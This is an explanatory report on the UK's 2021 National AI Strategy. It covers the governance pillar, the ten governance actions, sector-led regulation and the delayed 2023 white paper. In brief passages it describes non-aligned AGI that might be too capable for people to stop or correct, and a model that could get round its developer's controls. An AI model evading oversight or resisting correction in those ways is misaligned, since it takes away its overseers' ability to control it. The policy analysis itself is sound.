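# The governance pillar of the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy and its statement on the risk of artificial general intelligence

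## The 2021 strategy and what its governance pillar promised

The National AI Strategy is the UK government's ten-year plan for artificial intelligence, published on 22 September 2021. Most of it concerns investment and the spread of AI through the economy. About twelve of its sixty-odd pages deal with governance, meaning the laws, institutions and working practices that guide how people build and use a technology. There, ministers promised a white paper on regulation, a pilot hub for technical standards and a plan for an industry that checks whether AI systems are trustworthy. They also said they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

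The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is Command Paper 525. A command paper is a document that ministers present to Parliament on their own initiative, formally "by Command of Her Majesty". Presenting one does not make law, so no court can enforce the strategy, and a later government can drop any part of it without repealing anything. Its force is political, because ministers put commitments on the record, several of them with dates, and anyone can compare them with what followed.

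The Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI) published the strategy and took responsibility for delivering it. The office was a small policy team shared by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The secretaries of state, Nadine Dorries at DCMS and Kwasi Kwarteng at BEIS, signed the opening statements. Dorries had been in post for a week, but the strategy's substance predates her appointment. Officials had already taken its three-part structure and its short-, medium- and long-term actions to their outside advisers on 9 September, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2021).

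The strategy grew out of four years of policy. The computer scientist Wendy Hall co-chaired a government review of AI, published in October 2017 (Foundation for Science and Technology, 2022). In April 2018 the government and the AI industry agreed a "Sector Deal" worth nearly £1 billion, and new bodies followed: the Office for AI, the AI Council of outside experts, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's expert body on trustworthy use of data and AI. In January 2021 the Council published a "roadmap" of 16 recommendations that called above all for a national strategy.

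In 2021, few people outside the field had used anything like GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on most subjects, which the American company OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in November 2022. The National AI Strategy's everyday examples of AI are spam filters, navigation apps and recommendation systems, and its showpiece is AlphaFold, a program from the London company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. The strategy loosely defines AI in general as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them.

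### Three pillars

The government divided its plans into three pillars. The first is investment in what AI developers need, mainly skilled people, data, computing power and finance. The second is the spread of AI to every sector and region of the economy. Under the third, "Governing AI effectively", the government wanted Britain's way of governing AI to be the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation".

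Under the National AI Strategy, effective governance would give the UK a clear and proportionate framework for regulating AI that addressed actual harms, regulators with the skills and flexibility to apply it, and tools for dealing with AI's risks so that organisations could adopt the technology with confidence. The white paper belongs to the framework, while the plans for standards and assurance belong to the tools. In this scheme, trust and innovation support each other, because people and companies take up a technology more readily when they believe someone is checking it. The phrase "most trusted and pro-innovation" does not settle whether a government can maximise both at once.

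Ministers emphasised growth at the launch. The press release, the UK Government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, mentions the white paper and the standards hub among many measures for business and research. Neither the press release nor the statement to Parliament, DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), mentions artificial general intelligence.

### Terms

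A *regulator* is a public body with legal powers over some field of activity. Britain had no dedicated AI regulator in 2021, but existing regulators covered some uses of AI. The Information Commissioner's Office covered systems that used personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covered financial services, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covered medical products. The government leaned towards keeping this arrangement, mainly because it thought the harms of AI depend on where people use it, and said it would test that view while preparing the white paper. A *white paper* is a government document that sets out firm policy proposals, often before legislation. Like the strategy, it has no legal force of its own.

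A *technical standard* is a written specification of good practice. Experts from companies, governments and universities develop standards by consensus in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the UK. Firms generally follow standards by choice, though a law can allow them to meet a legal duty by complying with one. In 2021, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, were drafting standard 42001 on how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI.

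*AI assurance* means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The idea comes from accounting, where an outside auditor examines a company's books so that investors do not each have to. AI assurance methods include audits, certification schemes and impact assessments, which are structured estimates of whom a system might affect and how. Standards and assurance depend on each other, since an auditor needs a standard to judge a system against.

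*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. The National AI Strategy uses the term without defining it, and in places refers to "more general AI", which is vaguer and could include less capable systems. *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A *non-aligned* system pursues some other goal, and the worry about non-aligned AGI is that it might be too capable for people to stop or correct.

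### The ten actions and their dates

The governance pillar ends with a list of ten numbered actions. A summary table near the front of the document sorts the whole strategy's actions into the next 3 months, the next 6 months, and "12 months and beyond". The table below paraphrases the ten governance actions and dates each one using the closest entry in the summary table, counting from 22 September 2021. The Alan Turing Institute, which appears in the table below, is the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

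| No. | What the government undertook to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle a national position on regulating AI and publish it in a white paper | "Early 2022"; 22 March 2022 by the summary table |
| 2 | Publish the CDEI's roadmap for AI assurance, then keep developing an assurance industry | 22 December 2021 for the roadmap; none for the rest |
| 3 | Pilot an AI Standards Hub, and explore a toolkit to help British experts take part in writing global standards | 22 March 2022 for the pilot; "12 months and beyond" for the toolkit |
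| 4 | Keep working for international AI rules that reflect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 22 December 2021 for a joint approach across government; the rest open-ended |
| 5 | Support research on making AI trustworthy, transparent and easier to adopt | "12 months and beyond" |
| 6 | Publish how the Ministry of Defence will adopt and use AI | 22 December 2021 |
| 7 | Develop a standard for openness about algorithms across government | 22 March 2022 for the preparatory analysis; none for the standard |
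| 8 | Update the public sector's guidance on AI ethics and safety with the Alan Turing Institute | "12 months and beyond" |
| 9 | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | No direct entry; 22 March 2022 for a related task |
| 10 | Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | "12 months and beyond" |

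The government issued the strategy in two versions that define the middle period differently. The command paper gives it as the "next 6 months", while the web version, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), dated 22 September, gives it as the next 6 to 12 months. The command paper is labelled "Version 1.2", so the two headings may come from different drafts. The standards pilot and the analysis of algorithmic transparency were due by 22 September 2022 under the web version, six months later than under the command paper. Both versions of the numbered action give "early 2022" for the white paper.

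The ten actions and the summary table also do not match exactly. One table entry due within three months, on the role of data protection law in governing AI, has no counterpart among the ten actions. Conversely, the action on assessing long-term risk has no exact counterpart in the table. The closest entry is a promise to set up "horizon scanning functions", teams that systematically look for future developments, to make government more aware of AI safety. This is a narrower task, because a team can watch for new developments without anyone assessing how dangerous they are. On catastrophic risks, the numbered action is to learn to "anticipate and prevent" them, while the table entry is to find out what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI" and "mitigate" them.

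Outsiders can check six of the ten actions by looking for their results: the white paper, the assurance roadmap, the standards pilot, the defence document, the transparency standard and the revised guidance. Two others, continuing to engage with other countries and continuing to support research, are promises that a government can hardly fail to keep. The remaining two, on long-term and catastrophic risk, are the ones through which the government would have acted on its statement about AGI. They are hard to verify because officials might have done the work thoroughly and kept it confidential, as national security work often is, or hardly done it at all, and the public record could look much the same in either case.

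### How the government meant to account for itself

The strategy included three promises about checking progress. The UK Government said it would publish "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage by the end of 2021. It would separately publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals "to hold ourselves to account". The AI Council would help hold the government to account for the actions in the strategy.

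The plan came late. Rodden, the chief scientific adviser at DCMS, said in slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology that it would follow the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. It would describe how the government meant to monitor and deliver the strategy, and how much it was investing in AI. The UK Government published it on 18 July 2022, six and a half months after the end of 2021, as *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022). By then it was largely an account of what departments had already done.

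Officials had evidently drafted some indicators by 28 April 2022, when members of the AI Council (2022) discussed the "high-level indicators proposed to measure the impact" of the strategy and suggested publishing the reasoning behind them. Members also asked whether the Action Plan could report progress on individual actions in more detail. The plan, published eleven weeks later, contains no indicators. In it, ministers wrote that they were "committed to developing appropriate metrics" and were gathering new baseline data on the size of the AI sector, which they would revisit in later editions. They promised annual updates. In September 2022 the deputy head of the Office for AI told the AI Council (2022) that annual updates were still planned, but the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* page for the Action Plan (2022) lists only the July edition.

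No set of indicators published under the strategy's name has come to light since. The government did publish statistics on AI, such as DCMS's *AI activity in UK businesses* (2022), released that January, a study commissioned from the consultancy Capital Economics on how widely companies used AI and how that use might grow. The study measures the economy, but it does not show whether the government was meeting its governance commitments. In the foreword to a later survey, the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the responsible minister links the survey to monitoring a different plan, from 2025.

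That left the AI Council, which had about twenty members from companies, universities and public bodies, including Wendy Hall and DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim, and was chaired by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. The *National AI Strategy* promised to "renew and strengthen" its role. The Council was in a weak position to hold anyone to account. It had no basis in statute, as the UK Government's *AI Council* page notes, and the same two secretaries of state confirmed its membership. The Office for AI served as its secretariat, so the unit responsible for delivering the strategy also wrote the minutes of the committee meant to oversee delivery. Those minutes show members offering advice and asking for more detail, but they are brief summaries and may leave out sharper exchanges. An update on the strategy was on the agenda in April 2023. The minutes of that meeting (AI Council, 2023) cover the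 new white paper and a new taskforce on large AI models, but do not mention indicators for the strategy.

The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, twenty-one months into the strategy's ten years. In its notice of 7 July, *AI Council* (2023), the UK Government explained that members' fixed terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would take over. The notice gave that group no role in monitoring the strategy. That October, Hall told an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), "I could not tell you whether there is a functioning AI strategy". She spoke as a former member who no longer received briefings, and she added that research funding and doctoral training had continued. But she pointed out that no independent board was left to press the government on AI, and she wanted a new council to do so.

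The strategy formally runs until 2031, but in practice the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 has replaced it. An OECD analyst's entry of July 2026, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), describes the plan as the government's central AI strategy document. The plan has the kind of public progress tracking that ministers promised in 2021. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report counts 38 of 50 actions as met after one year, and a public dashboard tracks each action.

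## Why the strategy preferred to leave AI to existing regulators

Ministers leaned towards keeping sector-led regulation, under which Parliament passes no general AI law and each existing regulator deals with AI in its own field.

Some regulators enforce one body of law across the whole economy. The UK Government named the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) among these. Others, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), each oversee a single industry. If a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the FCA can ask whether the bank treats its customers fairly, the ICO whether it handles their data lawfully, and the EHRC whether it discriminates against, say, disabled applicants. None of them needs a law that mentions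 AI, because the bank has these duties whatever tools it uses.

The preference for existing regulators predated the strategy by three years. A House of Lords committee reported on AI in April 2018, and ministers replied that June in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). They agreed with the committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that sector regulators were best placed to judge what their fields needed. The words "at this stage" left room for a later change of policy. In December 2020 the committee again warned against cross-cutting regulation, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the 2018 committee had considered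 superintelligent machines and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". The policy that ministers inherited therefore addressed problems such as biased algorithms and the misuse of personal data.

### The government's four reasons

One reason ministers gave was that nobody can say exactly where an AI harm starts. If a lender's software turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group, the harm is discrimination, which a lender can commit without any software. The part of a system that counts as AI also keeps changing. A law that applied only to AI would invite disputes over whether a given program was AI, even though the rejected applicant's complaint would be the same either way.

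This is right about the harms, but AI can also make them harder to trace. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021), a reply to the strategy from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, pointed out that AI systems raise the same few legal problems wherever people use them: who acted, what caused the harm, who answers for it and who was in control. The rejected borrower may have an ordinary discrimination claim but no way to prove it, because neither she nor the bank can see why the software refused her. The government also soon had to draw a boundary. *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2022), the policy paper that preceded the white paper, told regulators to look for two features: adaptiveness, meaning that a system learns from data in ways people cannot easily follow, and autonomy, meaning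 that it acts without continuous human control.

The government's next reason was that uses of AI vary too much for one law. Even if Parliament passed one, someone would still have to work out the detail for each use. This is the best of the four arguments, and independent scholars accept it. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system which informs high-risk medical decisions deserves closer scrutiny than one which helps with supply-chain logistics, so a uniform rule may suit neither. But the argument only shows that specialists should work out the detail. It doesn't settle whether the law should also set common duties for all uses of AI, as the Equality Act does for all employers. Farmer and Parker proposed doing both, with binding rules for AI in all fields and a code of practice from each regulator to apply them.

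Speed was another consideration, since a regulator can issue guidance on its own authority, whereas a regime for all sectors needs long negotiation. The record partly supports this. The European Union published a draft AI Act in April 2021 and did not pass it until 2024. By mid-2022, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the ICO had issued several pieces of guidance on AI, and the MHRA had begun a programme on software and AI as medical devices. Other regulators were slower. Roberts and colleagues found that the EHRC produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021, although ministers themselves had named bias as one of the harms. They add that guidance protects people only as well as the law it is based on.

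Finally, the government said that AI arrives mixed up with other changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large online platforms. If an app sets a courier's shifts and pay, for example, his trouble may come from the software, his contract or the company's hold on the local market. A regulator whose remit covers the whole arrangement can deal with all of these. But in 2021 Britain had no regulator overseeing employment in general, so the courier would have had to take his complaint to several bodies or to a tribunal.

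### The problems ministers admitted, and their three options

The UK Government listed four weaknesses in its preferred approach. The first was inconsistency, because a company that sells one product to hospitals, banks and schools might face contradictory demands from their regulators.

Another difficulty was that regulators' responsibilities overlapped. Fairness, for example, has one meaning in the Equality Act, another in data protection law and a third in the FCA's guidance on treating customers fairly. When several regulators share responsibility for a problem, each may leave it to the others.

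Ministers also worried that people would come to see AI regulation as a branch of data protection, where the law was already well developed. Many AI systems use no personal data, and AI can cause harm without infringing anyone's privacy, for example if software that controls a chemical plant causes an explosion.

The last weakness was that international rules might overtake national ones. A British company that sells in Europe has to meet European rules whatever the UK government decides, and may prefer to build all its products to those rules. Roberts and colleagues feared that this would make Britain "a reluctant follower". They also raised a difficulty that ministers had left out, which is that regulators' responsibilities differ between the nations of the UK as well as between industries. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health and education policy, while data protection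 remains with Westminster.

The EU's 2021 draft AI Act instead set out one law for all sectors and sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring by public authorities, put duties such as testing and record-keeping on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most other uses alone. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport objected that a fixed central list of risks would soon go out of date and would treat similar-looking applications alike even when their dangers differed. The objection was partly right, as European legislators had to revise the draft before passing it because of large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. But they were able to revise it, and the final Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which the original draft had not dealt with.

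For the white paper, the British government promised to test three options:

- remove existing rules where evidence showed that they held back innovation needlessly
- keep the sector approach and make sure regulators could work flexibly within their remits
- add principles or rules specific to AI that would apply across all sectors

These options can be combined, since a government can drop a rule in one industry while adding a principle for all of them. Ministers said they might consider other possibilities, but they did not list creating a single regulator for AI as an option. In 2022 they proposed to keep the sector approach and add six cross-sector principles, later reduced to five, that would have no legal force. Regulators would decide what each principle meant in their field, and the government encouraged them to try guidance and voluntary measures first.

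### Fields without a regulator

Sector-led regulation relies on each sector having a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) lists fields where no single body has clear oversight. They include recruitment and employment, parts of education and policing, retail, and the work of central government departments, such as paying benefits and detecting tax fraud. In these fields, people depend mainly on data protection and equality law, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforce.

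The institute commissioned a law firm, AWO, to analyse three hypothetical cases: an employer that uses AI to manage shifts, a lender that analyses biometric data (measurements of a person's body or voice) as part of a mortgage application, and a Department for Work and Pensions chatbot that advises benefit claimants. The lawyers thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm by enforcing the law in the employer's case, and very unlikely to in the chatbot's. They rated the chance as medium for the mortgage lender, because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong powers. The borrower could also complain to a free ombudsman, whereas the worker might have to bring a civil claim. But the borrower would struggle to discover that the system had harmed her.

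These are lawyers' judgements about hypothetical cases, and a critic of the policy paid for them. The lawyers also assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill, which lapsed in 2024. Comparing the cases is still informative, because the same lawyers asked the same questions about each. The government's confidence looks reasonable where there is a strong sector regulator. The weak results come from areas that only the ICO and EHRC oversee, and AWO concluded that it was "not realistic" to expect those two to enforce the law thoroughly enough to protect people reliably.

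The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had already conceded much of this. It described British law on AI as a patchwork and noted that the ICO can issue fines for breaches of data protection law but the EHRC cannot do so for breaches of equality law. It said it would consider whether some regulators needed new powers, but it did not think they all needed equal ones. That is reasonable, since a body that oversees farriers hardly needs the powers of one that oversees banks, but it does not help benefit claimants or job applicants, who have no specialist regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested an AI ombudsman for them, possibly with a "backstop" regulator to apply the principles where nobody else would.

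### Powers, staff and money

The 2021 strategy acknowledged that only some regulators understood what AI meant for their work, and that all of them needed to. The government's Office for AI asked the Alan Turing Institute to assess how prepared they were. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, published in 2022, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields, and found "significant readiness gaps". Many regulators were at an early stage. They lacked knowledge and skills, struggled to recruit and keep specialists, and did not coordinate enough with one another. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, small, medium and large regulators all reported gaps, and most often mentioned organisational weakness in absorbing and using new knowledge about AI. Interviews show how regulators saw themselves and cannot measure how well they would handle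 a case, but the findings mattered because the government's approach relied on these regulators.

The institute recommended a politically independent, shared centre of expertise that regulators of any size could use. In 2023 ministers chose to pool expertise through new central functions within government. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the help but doubted that it would be enough without a large increase in the regulators' own budgets. It noted that regulation costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more in fields such as civil aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The industry body techUK also argued for more funding, and suggested that regulators could share experts and computing power if they did not receive it.

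Some regulators already worked together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, set up in 2020. The FCA joined in April 2021. The forum lets its members share knowledge, carry out joint research and avoid contradicting each other. By spring 2022 it had published studies of the harms and benefits of algorithms and of how auditors might examine them. But the forum is voluntary and small, and two of the five regulators that the 2021 strategy gave as examples, the MHRA and the EHRC, do not belong to it.

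In July 2026 the DRCF described how its four members were using generative AI in their own work. It said all four had given staff AI productivity tools, and SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026) reports that they had concentrated on rules for using such tools safely. The Turing researchers had distinguished between regulating AI and using AI to regulate. Staff who use these systems daily probably understand them better, but this gives a regulator no new power over the companies that make them.

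Evidence on regulators' powers and funding is less encouraging. After a parliamentary hearing on human rights on 4 February 2026, Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 British regulators have some remit over AI and none is dedicated to it. The EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom gave evidence at the hearing, and Computer Weekly concluded that regulators need more funding and closer cooperation to deal with AI's harms to human rights. Regulators have an obvious interest in asking for money, so the financial sector is a better test of the sector-led approach. Its regulators are well resourced and have strong powers, so if the approach works anywhere, it should work there.

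The House of Commons Treasury Committee examined how this approach was working in financial services. It took 84 written submissions and published its findings on 20 January 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Maddock-Jones's *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* reports the committee's conclusion that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". The committee complained mostly that regulators were passive and left firms to work out for themselves how existing rules applied to AI. It found that this gave firms "little practical clarity", as quoted in HFW's *AI in financial services*. Ministers had offered clarity as one of the main benefits of their approach in 2022.

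The Treasury disagreed with the committee. In April 2026 it replied that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks that technology, including AI, poses to consumers and financial stability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The strategy relied on the same reasoning in 2021. These duties do exist, but the committee's point was that firms could not tell what the duties required of them. Three months after the Treasury's reply, a review for the FCA, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, also raised the question of regulators' powers. Mills stopped short of asking for wholesale new AI regulation, but urged regulators to consider whether they need greater powers where increasingly autonomous systems cause harms that cannot be caught by supervising one firm at a time, according to Figueiredo's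 *UK watchdogs should assess AI powers gap, financial regulator told in review* (2026).

Political pressure has also affected how regulators use their powers. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2023 that the government was relying on regulators while weakening them, for instance by planning to let ministers approve the ICO's codes of practice. The bill containing that plan lapsed, but the pressure to favour growth continued under Labour. Ritchie and colleagues write that ministers replaced the head of the CMA in January 2025 after judging its plans to promote growth insufficient. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* says that the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published the same month, kept the regulators' role but shifted its focus, and contrasts the plan with the 2023 white paper, under which regulators were expected to use their enforcement powers.

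### A start-up with three kinds of advice

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport illustrated its approach with an imaginary start-up that has built a customer-service platform on a large language model. The company wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but holds back because it does not know what complying with the rules will cost. Under the government's proposals, regulators would apply the common principles to their own fields and issue joint or coordinated guidance so that the company could plan.

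The policy paper does not name the regulators concerned. Under the law in England, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the service | Regulator with the closest remit | What may escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Solicitors Regulation Authority, for solicitors and their firms | Most legal advice needs no licence, so a company without solicitors can give it |
| Financial advice | FCA | General information that stops short of recommending an investment |
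| Medical advice | MHRA, if the software counts as a medical device | A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose for it |
| Customers' personal data | ICO | Bad advice from a company that handles data lawfully |
| Unequal treatment of customers | EHRC | The EHRC can act but cannot impose fines |
| Misleading claims about the service | CMA | Harmful advice from a company that advertises honestly |

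A customer who has been hurt at work might ask the model, in one conversation, whether she can sue, how to invest a settlement and whether to keep taking her painkillers. The model might invent a legal deadline, a tax rule and a safe dose, all because it produces plausible text without checking whether it is true. She may have to complain to three regulators about this single fault, and there may be no regulator responsible for the legal advice. Coordinated guidance would help the start-up know what each regulator expects. But of the three specialist bodies, only the FCA belongs to the DRCF, so they would have to coordinate outside it.

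The start-up cannot fully repair the fault either, because another company trained the model and the start-up cannot retrain it. It can add warnings, check answers against a database or refuse medical questions, and a regulator can require such measures. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that regulators who oversee a technology only where it is used will struggle to reach the company best able to fix it, and that whoever bought the tool may then be held liable. Roberts and colleagues also warned that if regulators interpret the common principles differently, a business can seek out the regulator with the weakest requirements. The start-up in this example could begin with legal advice, for which it needs no licence.

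### Dangers that belong to no sector

Other dangers lie in the model itself rather than in a service sold to a customer. A model might give someone step-by-step help in making a dangerous virus, or get round its developer's controls. Either could happen before any bank, hospital or law firm had used the model. The MHRA oversees medicines and medical devices, and the FCA oversees finance. The ICO and the CMA can investigate the developer directly, but the ICO would look at whether it used personal data lawfully in training, and the CMA at whether it competes fairly. Under the 2021 arrangement, no regulator had the job of deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release.

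The governance pillar assigned long-term risk to the Office for AI, which had no powers over any company. In 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport restated the principle that government should regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It also asked regulators to focus on "real, identifiable" risks instead of hypothetical ones. This focus is sensible for everyday software, since it spares harmless products from needless rules, but it works badly for catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe that has not yet happened will always look hypothetical to regulators.

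Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that governments should regulate AI developers as well as users. Developers know more about what their models can do, and only they can change the training data or teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. If thousands of services run on a few models, one fault can also spread to all of them. They reply that most safety regulation covers both technology and its uses when others object that governments should regulate only uses. Aviation rules, for example, require manufacturers to show that an aircraft is safe, even though airlines must maintain it and pilots must be licensed to fly it.

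They take two other objections more seriously. Rules for developers might slow an industry the government relies on for growth, and Britain's market is small enough that companies might withdraw their models instead of complying. They argue that most of the gains will come from people using AI, so careful rules for a few developers need not reduce growth much. The risk of withdrawal is harder to dismiss. They propose keeping the rules close to what companies have already promised internationally and to what the EU requires, which limits how far Britain could go alone.

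Governments of both parties have moved towards this view. In its 2023 white paper, the Conservative government called specific rules for such models premature. By February 2024 it expected that all countries would eventually want binding requirements for the most capable models, but it thought the sector approach was enough for the time being. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop these models.

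Existing financial regulation offers a limited way to oversee these companies. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the financial system, and financial regulators can then directly oversee its services to the industry. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence for its decisions, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Designation would let regulators examine whether a model's failure could bring down a bank's services, but their remit would still not cover whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

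## The white paper promised for early 2022

The 2021 strategy left the details of this arrangement to a white paper due in early 2022. Ministers published it on 29 March 2023, about a year late, though in July 2022 they had published a shorter policy paper with most of the same ideas. Both documents rely on voluntary principles. Ministers later proposed one legal duty to support those principles, but no government has legislated for it. In 2024 Labour promised a different law on the most powerful models, which it has not introduced.

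### Two missed dates

| Date | What happened | Prime minister | Digital secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2021 | Ministers promise the white paper for "early 2022" | Boris Johnson | Nadine Dorries |
| 18 July 2022 | Ministers publish the policy paper and promise the white paper "later in the year" | Johnson, who has announced his resignation | Dorries |
| 26 September 2022 | The call for views on the policy paper closes | Liz Truss | Michelle Donelan |
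| 7 February 2023 | A new department takes over AI policy | Rishi Sunak | Donelan |
| 29 March 2023 | Ministers publish the white paper | Sunak | Donelan |

The political turmoil of 2022 cannot explain why the government missed the first date. The prime minister, both secretaries of state and both departments that launched the strategy were still in place in early 2022, and Johnson did not announce his resignation until 7 July. In the policy paper, Dorries gave no reason for the missed date and asked for views before a white paper "later in the year". By then the government had decided to consult on an outline first, a step not listed among the strategy's ten actions. That decision may have caused the delay, or officials may have published an outline because the white paper wasn't ready, but the public record doesn't establish which.

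The turmoil is a much more plausible explanation for the second delay. Donelan replaced Dorries on 6 September 2022, and the call for views closed on 26 September, which left three months to read the responses and finish a white paper before the end of the year. The business department, which shared the Office for AI with Donelan's department, had three secretaries of state between July and October. In February 2023, seven weeks before the white paper came out, Sunak broke up both departments and moved AI policy to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). These changes probably slowed the work, although Donelan was in charge of it from before the call for views closed until the white paper was published.

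Another likely cause of the delay was a review of how Britain regulates new technologies. In November 2022 the Treasury asked Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, to lead the review, and his report on digital technology came out in mid-March 2023. The white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), cites his review and accepts one of its main recommendations, a "sandbox" in which companies can try out AI products under regulators' supervision. Officials could hardly have settled that part of the text before they knew what Vallance would recommend, but nothing published shows that ministers held the white paper back for him.

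### The outline of July 2022

In 2021 ministers had mostly explained why existing regulators should deal with AI. Ten months later the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport put more weight on what was wrong with the existing rules. It found them unclear, overlapping, inconsistent between regulators, and in places missing. The gaps it listed included how to explain decisions made with AI, how to give developers a reason to put safety first, and how to establish who is responsible when several companies have contributed to a system.

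The department's evidence was mostly about business confidence, and some of it was weak. It cited a survey in which 70% of businesses wanted more information about legal requirements, but the question was about collecting, using and sharing data. It also pointed to Meta, which had shut down facial recognition on Facebook in November 2021 and blamed unclear rules. That was a worldwide decision by an American company, so it is hard to attribute to British law.

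The central proposal was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Facial recognition software can unlock a phone or pick people out of a crowd for the police. The program may be much the same in both cases, but a mistake would have different consequences. Under the proposal, each regulator would set requirements based on the consequences in its own field.

The department considered three ways to define which AI its rules would cover. The EU's draft law had a relatively fixed definition, which helps to make rules uniform across many countries, but British ministers thought a single definition would miss differences between applications and hold back innovation. They could also have let regulators decide for themselves what counted as AI, but then companies would not have known whether the rules applied to them, and courts might have written a different definition for each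 sector.

They chose the third option, which was to describe AI by two core characteristics, adaptiveness and autonomy, and let regulators write more detailed definitions for their own fields. Both characteristics make legal problems worse, because even the maker of an adaptive system may be unable to explain why it reached a decision, and it is harder to say who is responsible for what an autonomous system does.

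This shows a regulator why AI might need special attention, which a list of techniques would not, and it will not go out of date when the techniques change. But regulators' definitions can still diverge, which was the department's own objection to having no boundary. A company gains little certainty from the two characteristics if the medicines regulator treats its product as AI and the financial regulator treats it as ordinary software.

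The department then proposed six principles for all sectors and asked regulators to "interpret, prioritise and implement" them. Because they could prioritise, regulators were free to decide that a principle mattered little in their field. The principles would have no statutory force "in the first instance", though ministers said they would keep that choice under review. Ministers invited comments for ten weeks.

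### The white paper of March 2023

DSIT kept the structure and reduced the six principles to five, mainly by merging the first two.

| 2022 policy paper | 2023 white paper |
|---|---|
| AI is used safely | Safety, security and robustness |
| AI is technically secure and works as designed | Safety, security and robustness |
| AI is appropriately transparent and explainable | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
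| Considerations of fairness are built into AI | Fairness |
| An identifiable person or company is responsible for AI | Accountability and governance |
| People have clear ways to contest a decision or get redress | Contestability and redress |

The merger removed little of substance. The two original principles covered different failures, since a system can work as designed and still injure someone, but the new heading is broad enough to include both.

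The bigger change was at the centre of government. In 2022 ministers had proposed only a small layer of coordination between regulators. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, many of those who commented argued strongly for more, and the white paper gave government six "central support functions":

- monitoring how well the framework works
- assessing AI risks across the economy
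- scanning for new developments and gaps in the rules
- supporting testbeds and sandboxes
- educating businesses and the public
- keeping British rules compatible with other countries'

Government would carry out these functions itself at first, and the department said they would not involve creating an AI regulator. This was awkward because one of the functions was to judge whether the framework was working, so the department would be judging a framework it had designed.

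The white paper's proposal also did not fully solve the problem it identified. Businesses had told the department that the lack of AI rules covering every sector made them uncertain. The department answered that its framework would make clear that AI was subject to "cross-cutting, principles-based regulation". But principles that no regulator has to apply and no company has to obey are a weak form of regulation. Although they could make regulators' guidance more alike, which is of some use to a company that deals with several of them, they could not show the company what the law required.

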